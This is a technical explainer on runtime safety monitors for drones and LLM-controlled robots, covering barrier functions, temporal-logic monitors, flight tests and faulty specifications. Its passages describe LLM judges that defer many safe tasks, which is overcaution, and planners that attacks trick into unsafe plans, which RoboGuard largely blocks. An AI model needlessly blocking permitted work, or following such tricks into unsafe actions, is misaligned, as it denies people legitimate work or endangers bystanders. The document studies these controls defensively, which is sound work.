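A Simplex switch can be abrupt. A control barrier function lets software adjust the command gradually. It is a number h that is zero or more while the vehicle is safe, and the software permits only commands that satisfy:

```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α(h)
```

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as h nears zero, and at zero h must not shrink at all.

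For the drone approaching the hospital zone, let d be its distance from the boundary, v its speed towards it, a its maximum braking and u its forward acceleration. With the simplest choice, α(h) = γh, the calculation is:

```
h                    = 2·a·d − v²
rate of change of h  = −2·v·(a + u)
so the limit on u is:   u ≤ −a + γ·h / (2·v)
```

The speed has to be part of h because acceleration does not change the distance immediately. With v = 15, a = 3 and γ = 1, the limits are:

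| Distance to the boundary | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 225 | 4.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 135 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 52.5 m | 90 | 0 |
| 45 m | 45 | −1.5 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 37.5 m | 0 | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

The software chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one the autopilot requested. A drone at a steady 15 metres a second therefore flies normally until 52.5 metres and then begins to slow. A Simplex monitor with no delay would not intervene until 37.5 metres and would then brake fully. With a larger γ, the software intervenes later and more sharply.

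Researchers disagree about whether such filters avoid chattering, in which control flips rapidly between two commands. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them for this purpose, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the filters' problems, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem during flight. The paper favours Simplex where computing power is limited.

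### Monitors built from formulas

The automaton that tracks a formula's progress can also serve as a monitor. For the photo clause, it can block the command to end the mission until the vehicle has taken the photograph.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) added a safety monitor to robots that a language model controls one action at a time. A translator turned English rules into linear temporal logic, experts checked the formulas, and an automaton tested each proposed action. If an action would break a rule or make one impossible to satisfy later, the software blocked it and told the model why, so that the model could choose again. In one example, the model tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf, but the automaton blocked this because the rules still required the robot to visit a television and deliver some mail.

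The researchers tested GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with one to five rules:

| Arrangement | Kept the rules: moving between rooms | Kept the rules: handling objects | Completed the task: rooms, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not given the rules | 38% | 30% | 90%, 94% |
| Model given the rules in English | 56% | 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Safety chip, formulas not checked | 84% | 94% | 76%, 88% |
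| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% | 98%, 98% |

The set-up nearly guaranteed the perfect scores, because the simulator supplied the true value of every predicate. The third row is more informative about a vehicle whose operator cannot read temporal logic. Wrong formulas let some violations through and blocked actions that the task needed. GPT-4 is long superseded, and a current model might follow the English rules better.

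Newer systems check a whole plan or command before the robot moves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, in which a trusted language model turns safety rules into temporal logic and conventional software changes any plan that conflicts with them. Under the strongest attempts to trick the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent. The protection still depends on that model writing the right rules.

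A system can easily reject unsafe commands if it also rejects many safe ones. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which authorised none of the known-unsafe tasks in its tests. Language models acting as judges also authorised none, but they deferred so many safe tasks that the paper calls them impractical.

LogicGuard, another system covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, turns mistakes in completed runs into new temporal-logic rules and removes rules that trigger too often. Removing such rules could be dangerous for a drone that works beside a hospital, since a ban on entering the hospital zone may trigger often because the drone needs the ban.

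The checks take little time. *Soteria* (2026) tested a monitor on a software agent for airline customer service, and the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. The monitor blocked invalid tool calls early, so the agent didn't have to recover from them.

### Evidence from flight

The US Air Force began fitting runtime assurance to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before the system recovered it.

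AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These figures are strong evidence that a simple monitor and fallback can work in service, but they don't show how often the system fails.

The designers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers tested when pilots themselves would pull up, and decided that the system should act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An operator whose drone kept abandoning its search for no good reason might likewise loosen its limits.

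Auto GCAS supervises human pilots, while the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries experimental flight software, provides evidence about learned controllers. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis) describes its tests of machine-learning agents with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s. The Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models. ADBR reports that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulation and that early flights also carried a safety pilot, so the safety trips were not the only protection.

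In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. A parallel campaign tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for them. Lockheed Martin used the same aircraft to test AI it developed for evading missiles. Assessing its own work, the company told The Aviationist (2026) that the tests proved such agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time".

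The most detailed published results come from a barrier-function monitor on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The software mixed the pilot's commands with those of a fallback, a level turn away from the boundary:

```
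command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command
```

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. In all 14 tests, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and geofence. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor as the pilot tried to fly below it. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to.

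Evidence for uncrewed vehicles is more limited. Before the jet flights, the same group used the method on a quadrotor that a human was steering remotely, and it stopped from over 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a geofence. *VASO* (2026) checks 400 generated plans for a PX4 drone and a Jackal ground robot against temporal-logic rules, which tests the plans more than it tests protection during a mission.

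### What a monitor cannot guard

A monitor protects only against what it can measure. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a terrain database, so it cannot avoid a structure missing from the database. If jamming shifts a drone's estimated position by 60 metres, the drone can brake as designed and still stop inside the hospital zone. A monitor for the photo clause would also depend on the camera software recognising the truck. Engineers can add checks for failed sensors, but the vehicle then needs a fallback that works without those sensors.

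A safe fallback may not exist. Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so the monitor has to keep enough energy in reserve to land or return. A damaged battery can lose that reserve before the monitor responds. A vehicle under attack is an easy target if it hovers and may lead the enemy to the launch point if it flies home. Auto GCAS does not activate if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

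Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. One design deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses the fence. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a drone may enter the hospital zone to avoid another aircraft.

A drone can search the wrong area while staying well within its limits on place and speed, because those limits don't test whether it was given the right task. A monitor built from the mistranslated order would even enforce the wrong task.

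### The same monitors on an end-to-end controller

Designs other than the translator-only one can also use runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues stress that it works with any primary controller, whatever its structure, and Yang and colleagues make the same point about the safety chip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex specifically for learned controllers, which may propose any action but control the vehicle only while the monitor allows it.

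A drone controlled end-to-end by a neural network could have the same hospital fence, speed limit and return timer as one with a translator-only design. It could also have rules specific to the mission. A separate translator could turn "stay out of the hospital zone" into G ¬hospital for the monitor, while the neural network received the original sentence. The monitor could then keep the drone out of the hospital zone, but it couldn't make the network search all of Area B.

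## How can a vehicle meet its specification and still not do what was meant?

Planners, model checkers and runtime monitors take the formula as given. If it differs from what the commander meant, the planner can still find a mission that satisfies it, the model checker's proof will still be valid, and a monitor built from the formula will not detect the error. Even the best translators get some orders wrong, so a person or a program has to compare the formula with the order before launch.

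### Wrong formulas with valid proofs

Written correctly, the commander's order is:

F[0,1200](searched ∧ home) ∧ G ¬hospital ∧ G(truck → F photo)

A translator could easily split the first clause in two:

F[0,1200] searched ∧ F[0,1200] home

The second part is already true at take-off, so a planner that minimises effort will leave the vehicle in Area B, wherever the search finishes. This problem doesn't show up in the robustness score either, because an "eventually" clause is scored at its best moment in the 20 minutes, and the vehicle has the maximum possible score before it moves.

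A misplaced bracket can change what must hold throughout the mission. The photo clause, G(truck → F photo), requires a photograph after every detection. Moving one bracket gives (G truck) → F photo, which means "if a truck is in view throughout the mission, take a photograph at some point". No truck is in view at take-off, so the vehicle never has to photograph anything.

Brackets also determine when a time limit starts. *ClarifySTL*, a system that questions users about unclear requirements before translating them, has this fault in its own worked example. The clarified requirement is that one signal must decrease for 30 seconds, starting from the moment another signal first exceeds 0.2. The printed formula is:

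F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The G ("always") is outside the scope of the F ("eventually"), so its 30 seconds run from the start of the recording. Under the same formula, a drone told to find a truck and then keep it in view for 30 seconds would have to keep it in view for the first 30 seconds of the flight.

A formula can fail to capture what "until" means in two ways. The formula ¬hospital U (searched ∧ home) requires the vehicle to finish the search and come home, and to stay out of the hospital zone until it has done so. A weaker operator, usually written W, doesn't require the vehicle to finish or come home, so if the translator uses W, a vehicle that never takes off satisfies the formula. In everyday English, "until" also suggests that the activity then stops, but U doesn't require this. If "Keep transmitting until you reach Area B" is translated as transmit U area_B, a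 vehicle can satisfy the formula and still give away its position by transmitting inside Area B.

A formula can also be wrong because it lacks a rule that the commander took for granted. The order gives no flying height, so a planner could send the drone across a school playground at head height. The order also has no instruction to turn the camera on. A drone that searches with its camera off detects no trucks, so it satisfies the photo clause without taking a picture. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, which means that a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" holds because the first part never happens.

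Errors that make an order too strict are more likely to be noticed than errors that make it too loose. One of the Pentagon's sample orders tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Written as hold U threat, it requires a threat to cross eventually. No controller can guarantee that, so synthesis software would report a failure. All the errors above except the mistimed 30 seconds make the order too loose, which only makes planning easier.

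### Can people spot the error?

Quartey notes that people can inspect the translation and the map of what each phrase refers to, to check whether they express the task the user intended. Experiments suggest that people are poor at this kind of inspection.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people with a grid-based game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), allowed a plan that lost, or could not be met by any plan. They were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50 percent.

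Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were wrong about most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of looking for a losing one. A commander could easily make the same mistake with the split deadline clause, and would probably picture the vehicle searching Area B and flying home. That mission satisfies the formula, but so does one that ends in Area B.

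On average, participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

The task was new to the participants, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real operations. An operator who knows the vehicle might do better. On the other hand, the game had one clear definition of winning, and its opponents never moved.

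In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they worked through examples. This time, the 55 participants had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Before answering, two groups had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

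| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often drawn routes that did meet it. In those cases, they understood what the formula allowed but had not thought of the route that would lose. One participant found a better approach by imagining the robot as "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

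In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how well people understand LTL, after two of them heard a speaker explain it incorrectly at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The participants were two groups of students who had taken lectures on LTL and a group of researchers who had used or encountered it before.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
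|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula from English: wrong | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English: wrong | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Without it, G ¬hospital becomes ¬hospital, which bans the vehicle from the hospital zone only at the first step. Half of the larger student group and nine of the 11 later students misread "until" in the weak sense, which doesn't require the second event to happen.

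The participants made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which gives some support to a design in which a machine writes the formulas and a person checks them. But the test formulas were short, and even researchers misread about one in seven.

A good interface can help with easier tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used one to write and interpret queries, expressed in LTL on finite traces, about a simulated car's behaviour. Most did well, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints. They were describing particular behaviour, which is easier than judging every mission that a specification allows.

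### Reading the formula back

One remedy is to turn the formula back into English and ask the commander to confirm it. Siu and colleagues tested a version of this by showing some specifications as indented English text. Participants preferred the text to the formulas but were no more accurate with it.

A commander would probably approve the faulty deadline, F[0,1200] home, even if it were read back faithfully as "at some moment in the first 20 minutes, the vehicle is at the launch point". If a language model writes the read-back, it may change this to "the vehicle returns within 20 minutes", which matches the order but not the formula. Fixed templates avoid that problem. Software could also add that the vehicle meets this requirement before take-off.

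Wang, Luo and colleagues automated the comparison in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026). GPT-5.2 translated each formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 scored how well the result matched the original order. As a second signal, the system translated each order five times and measured how often the formulas agreed. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong translation looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50 percent for a useless signal.

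| Signal | Signal temporal logic | SpaTiaL, a language for spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | 63.4% | 87.1% |
| Agreement among five translations | 65.5% | 86.7% |
| Both combined | 70.6% | 92.0% |

The translators' error rates also differed. GPT-5.2, working from 20 examples, got 48 percent of the temporal-logic formulas wrong, while a small model trained for SpaTiaL got about 15 percent wrong. Even when all five temporal-logic translations agreed, 37.5 percent were wrong. Some of these errors are due to the test, which pairs 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas.

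Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide whether to release or withhold a formula. They calibrate the threshold on translations already known to be right or wrong. When they limited released errors to 10 percent of all orders, including those whose formulas the system withheld, it released 34.7 percent of the temporal-logic formulas. If errors reach that limit, 10 of every 34.7 released formulas, or about 29 percent, will be wrong. A commander who took the limit to mean that 90 percent of released formulas were right would trust them too much.

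Asking the commander a specific question is more promising than asking for general approval. *ClarifySTL* generates several formulas for an ambiguous requirement, translates them back into English and asks the user about the differences. In a human evaluation, it clarified 93.8 percent of defective requirements. However, its questions about ambiguity cover only points where the formulas differ, so a misreading they all share won't prompt a question. Schön and colleagues instead set out to build a translator that never asks for clarification. That suits a vehicle cut off from its operator, but the commander loses a chance to catch a mistake.

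### Testing the formula by software

Some faults are detectable without knowing what the commander meant. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise English requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed v would go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote:

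F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the implication is true at the start. The formula should have used "and" instead of the implication arrow.

Dokhanchi and colleagues describe three automatic checks. A validity check finds formulas that every run satisfies or that no run can satisfy. A redundancy check looks for a clause that the others imply. A vacuity check replaces one predicate at a time with "false" and tests whether the original formula still implies the altered one. If it does, that predicate adds nothing. For example, in "the vehicle is home now, or will be home at some point in the next 10 seconds", the first half is unnecessary because "the next 10 seconds" includes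 the present.

Hardware engineers have used such checks for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues at IBM that about 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

The faulty versions of the commander's order are harder to catch because each one rules out some imaginable mission. They pass all three checks unless the software also has facts about the vehicle:

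| Fault | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| F[0,1200] home as a separate clause | Adding the fact that the vehicle starts at home, which makes the clause redundant |
| (G truck) → F photo | Adding the fact that no truck is in view at take-off, which makes the clause redundant |
| W in place of U | Testing whether a vehicle that never takes off satisfies the order |
| No rule about the camera | Testing a search with the camera off |

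Somebody has to think of the last test in advance, since no analysis of a formula can identify every rule it should have contained. Standing rules are a better remedy, because engineers can write limits on height, camera use and distance from people once and add them to every mission.

Simulation can reveal errors that a reader would miss, because a drone parked in Area B at the end of the mission is easy to see. But one simulation shows only the plan that the planner produced. If that plan brings the drone home to save battery, the commander won't discover that the formula allows it to stay out. A simulation without trucks also leaves the photo clause untested. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore flag test runs in which the "if" part of a rule never occurs.

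Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could automatically show people edge cases, such as missions that only just satisfy the specification. Low robustness scores would help find a route that barely avoids the hospital zone, but they would not reveal the missing return, because the faulty deadline clause always has the highest possible score. Software could instead use the planner to search for a mission that satisfies the formula but does not end at the launch point. If such a mission exists, the commander could see it on a map and reject it without reading any logic.

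People tend to approve a specification when they are shown only one, so Siu and colleagues also propose showing them several and asking which is valid. When two translations differ, software can find a mission that satisfies only one of them and show it to the commander, who says whether they would accept it.

### Checking one translation against another

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm-robot system has the most complete automated check. One copy of Claude writes the plan and another writes the formula, GPT-5 judges sample runs of the formula, and SPIN compares the plan with the formula. A human could judge the sample runs instead, but the experiments used GPT-5.

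The researchers kept the two copies of Claude apart because they found that sharing even trivial information biased the copies. One request was to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings at each tree, one at each, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the sample runs, and the model that wrote the formula then corrected its interpretation.

Broken down by type of request, the results of the five attempts at each mission were:

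| Type of request | Missions | Success rate per mission | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "less than 30°C" | 5 | 80–100% | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit, such as "low" | 5 | 40–100% | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Wording made a large difference in one case. A mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the request was explicit, but in only two of five when it was implicit. Five attempts are too few to establish high reliability, because a system that succeeds only 55 percent of the time would get five out of five about one time in 20.

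The checks also cover less than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. In the paper's example formula, most predicates are names of actions, such as "moveToNorthMostTree". SPIN can confirm that the plan contains the right actions in the right order, but not that the robot has picked the northernmost tree.

If GPT-5 rejects the sample runs, the system rewrites the formula. If GPT-5 approves them but SPIN then finds a mismatch, the system treats the plan as faulty and rewrites it instead. So if GPT-5 wrongly approves a faulty formula, the system may change a correct plan until it has the same fault.

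The checks can all miss the same problem, as they did when the farmer's 300-foot row was too long for the field. Neither copy of Claude accounted for the field's dimensions, and GPT-5's check didn't catch the mistake either. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that such an error could put the robot in a dangerous position, and they call for checks on constraints that apply to every mission.

Comparing two translations reveals a mistake only if the translations differ. Suppose both models translate "photograph any you find" as meaning that one photograph of one truck is enough. The plan and formula will agree, and SPIN will report no error. GPT-5 might detect the mistake if a sample run included two trucks, but not if every run included only one. Greenman and colleagues make the same point about people, noting that no counterexample will reveal a mistake if the system and the formula are wrong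 in the same way.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, especially when both were accurate models overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

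Using models from different companies, as the farm system does, offers limited protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasting errors and found a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Answering legal questions and forecasting are different tasks from translation, so these figures may not apply exactly. But Wang and colleagues found signs of the same problem with temporal logic, where averaging three ways of judging a translation raised the detection score only from 63.5 to 65.6 percent.

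Suppose two models each misread 10 orders in 100, and their specifications are compared to catch mistakes. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same order about once in 100 orders. If they misread the same 10 orders and choose the same wrong reading 87 percent of the time, about nine wrong specifications will pass the comparison. Shared errors therefore make a second model much less protective than its accuracy suggests.

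A more independent check would use information that did not come through a language model. The commander could draw the hospital zone on a map and enter "20 minutes" in a box, and ordinary software could compare both with the formula. This would make spoken orders somewhat less convenient, but only for the clauses where a mistake would matter most.

### Finding and correcting the error afterwards

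Wrong requirements are a problem for software in general, not only for translator-only designs. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors. An end-to-end network given the commander's order can also interpret "any" as one truck, but it does not have to record that interpretation. Its internal state is a large set of numbers with no agreed translation into English, whereas each part of a formula has a defined meaning.

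This makes a wrong formula much easier to investigate. If a drone comes home without photographs, an engineer can retrieve the formula and test the flight recording against it. If the recording violates the formula, the fault lies in the planning or the flight. Otherwise, the engineer can look for the clause that allowed the failure and find (G truck) → F photo. Because the engineer already knows what went wrong, this is easier than imagining every possible failure before launch, as a commander must.

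The engineer can then search the log for other orders with the same misplaced bracket, add a check that rejects it, and rerun the old orders to confirm that the check works. With an end-to-end network, engineers can record what the vehicle received and did, and can retrain the network on the failed mission. But they have no written interpretations of earlier orders to search, and they must retest the network to find out whether other behaviour has changed.

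## What does a proof mean when its terms are read off by a neural network?

Even a formula that matches the commander's intention can fail if the vehicle's software assigns the wrong truth values to its predicates. The formulas G ¬hospital and G(truck → F photo) write "hospital" and "truck" in the same way, but the software computes them differently. It computes "hospital" by comparing the vehicle's position with an outline on a map. "Truck" comes from a detector, a trained neural network that draws boxes around objects in camera images and gives each box a class and a confidence score. "Truck" is true when a box labelled as a truck scores above a threshold chosen by an engineer.

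Position error is a distance, so engineers can allow for it with a margin. If they know that the position estimate is never more than 5 metres out, they can enlarge the hospital zone by 5 metres, and a proof about the larger zone also covers the real one. No such margin can cover a truck that the detector misses. Engineers train a network to recognise trucks because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show one, so a proof has no definition of "truck" to check the detector against.

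### Satisfying the formula by seeing nothing

A detector that never fires satisfies the photo clause vacuously, as does a switched-off camera. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the clause easier to satisfy.

The effect of an error depends on the predicate's place in the formula:

| Requirement | If the detector misses the object | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
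| Photograph every truck: G(truck → F photo) | The formula holds without a photograph | The vehicle wastes time on a photograph |
| Find a truck: F truck | The search continues past the truck | The formula holds although no truck is there |
| Keep away from people: G ¬person_near | The vehicle can approach a person while the formula holds | The vehicle makes a needless detour |

### Twelve false alarms in 20 minutes

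A detector that processes 10 frames a second sees 12,000 frames in a 20-minute mission. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of them, it will raise 12 on average. A drone that spends 30 seconds photographing each one loses six of its 20 minutes. A 95 percent chance of no false alarms would require a rate of about one in 234,000 frames, assuming errors are independent.

If errors in different frames were independent, as assumed above, missed trucks would hardly matter. A truck in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, and a detector that misses it in 20 percent of frames would practically never miss it in all 50. But real errors are correlated, because consecutive frames are so similar. *CODEI* (2025) models a detector's error rates as depending on factors such as the object's size and colour, the sensor's resolution and the weather, most of which barely change in five seconds. A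 detector that misses a truck under camouflage netting in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A shed roof that resembles a truck can trigger the detector for as long as it is in view, so the 12 false alarms might all come from one roof rather than from 12 different places.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which makes the predicate true only after several detections in a row. How well it works depends on the correlation:

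| Consecutive frames required | Delay | False alarms if frames are independent | False alarms if one roof causes all 12 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | About 0.00001 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.2 seconds | Practically none | None |

The 13-frame rule removes the roof, but it also removes any truck visible for less than 1.3 seconds, perhaps through a gap in the trees.

Research on driving shows that consecutive perception errors can lead to crashes. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines cases where the car in front disappears from the software's view for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared,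 the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the motorway runs ended in a collision.

Many other errors have little effect. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scored errors by the braking, steering or loss of speed they would cause. Between 65 and 93 percent fell below the study's chosen thresholds for a critical error. The error rate per frame is therefore a poor measure of danger, and testing the detector alone can't replace testing the whole vehicle.

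### Putting the uncertainty into the formula

Belief-based temporal logics replace "there is a truck" with a statement such as "the probability of a truck is at least 90 percent". The photo clause becomes G(P(truck) ≥ 0.9 → F photo), and software updates the probability after each frame.

Suppose a detector fires in 80 percent of frames that show a truck and 0.1 percent of frames that don't. Each detection then multiplies the odds of a truck by 800. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, one detection raises the probability to about 7 percent and a second raises it to about 98 percent. This calculation treats the frames as independent. If a shed roof that triggers the detector in one frame would also trigger it in the next, the second detection adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 7 percent.

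*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) accumulates evidence from successive images in this way to judge whether a drone can land safely. It also uses a fixed geometric rule to require that the site be large enough for the aircraft. The drone landed stably in simulation and laboratory tests, but strong evidence of a safe surface still depends on the image model.

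Other logics give each predicate a range of possible margins instead of a probability. If the vehicle is somewhere between 8 and 14 metres from a person, "at least 5 metres away" is true, "at least 20 metres away" is false, and "at least 10 metres away" is undecided. The whole formula can then also be undecided, and engineers must choose what the vehicle does in that case.

Some logics are designed for the output of detectors. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), Spatiotemporal Perception Logic can refer to individual objects and their positions in two or three dimensions. A specification written in it could therefore require a photograph of each detected truck. The paper's own logic uses no named classes and instead compares images through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the images.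 Both logics make it easier to state requirements about what a camera sees, but the truth of those statements still depends on a network's output.

### Guarantees calibrated on past images

Conformal prediction, which can also tell a translator when to ask for help, can set a detector's threshold from images with known contents. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate in two stages. They first set the confidence threshold, so that missed objects count as errors, and then adjust the boxes and classes. With n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the first stage chooses the highest threshold for which:

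```
n/(n+1) × (average share of objects missed)  +  1/(n+1)   ≤   α
```

With 200 calibration images and a 20 percent limit, the detector may miss at most 19.6 percent of objects in the calibration set. The expected share of missed objects in new images from the same source is then no more than 20 percent. Some other conformal methods give guarantees only for objects the detector has found, so they don't limit how many it misses.

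Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, raises under this guarantee. When they calibrated it separately for each kind of bad weather, it missed 18.8 to 19.4 percent of objects, within the 20 percent limit, and raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog.

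A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even 1.6 false alarms per image is 1,600 times the rate in the 12-alarm example. These were traffic scenes with several kinds of object, though, so the figures don't transfer directly to trucks seen from a drone.

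The software also has to know which threshold to use, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone. They note that a miss "leaves no trace at run time", so a vehicle would have no direct sign that it was using the wrong threshold.

One proposal is to let the user set λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software would estimate the probability that each detection is real and keep it if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the cut-off is 50 percent, so the drone would photograph a shape that is 60 percent likely to be a truck. With λ = 0.5, the cut-off is 67 percent, so it would not. The commander's order doesn't include λ, so somebody has to choose it, ideally before the mission. A planned extension would add a guarantee on the miss rate.

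*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to whole formulas. A network estimates quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian, and the monitor subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin. If the estimated margin is 3 metres and the allowance is 1 metre, the monitor guarantees a margin of at least 2 metres with 90 percent probability. It reports "safe" only if the reduced margin is positive.

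The guarantee can cover either one randomly chosen moment or every moment of a run. The second needs a much larger allowance because it must cover the worst error in the run:

| Rule about clearance | Actually safe | Reported safe, guarantee for one moment | Reported safe, guarantee for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions, simulated crossing | 98% | 76.1% | 8.1% |
| Three directions, Waymo driving data | 100% | 76.8% | 43.4% |

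These results come from the better of two monitors in each case. Under the stronger guarantee, a vehicle that stopped whenever the monitor could not report "safe" would hardly move in the simulated crossing. The Waymo images were also simplified overhead views drawn from recorded data, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would work with an ordinary camera.

### Contracts that limit the error

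A perception contract limits a network's error under stated conditions. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: under those conditions, the network's output always falls within the range that the contract gives for the true situation.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever output in that range its controller receives.

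For example, a contract might state that when a vehicle is 40 metres ahead in light rain, the network will estimate its distance at between 36 and 44 metres. Engineers can then prove that the controller brakes in time for any estimate in that range. They can't prove that the network's estimates will stay within it, so they test this on data.

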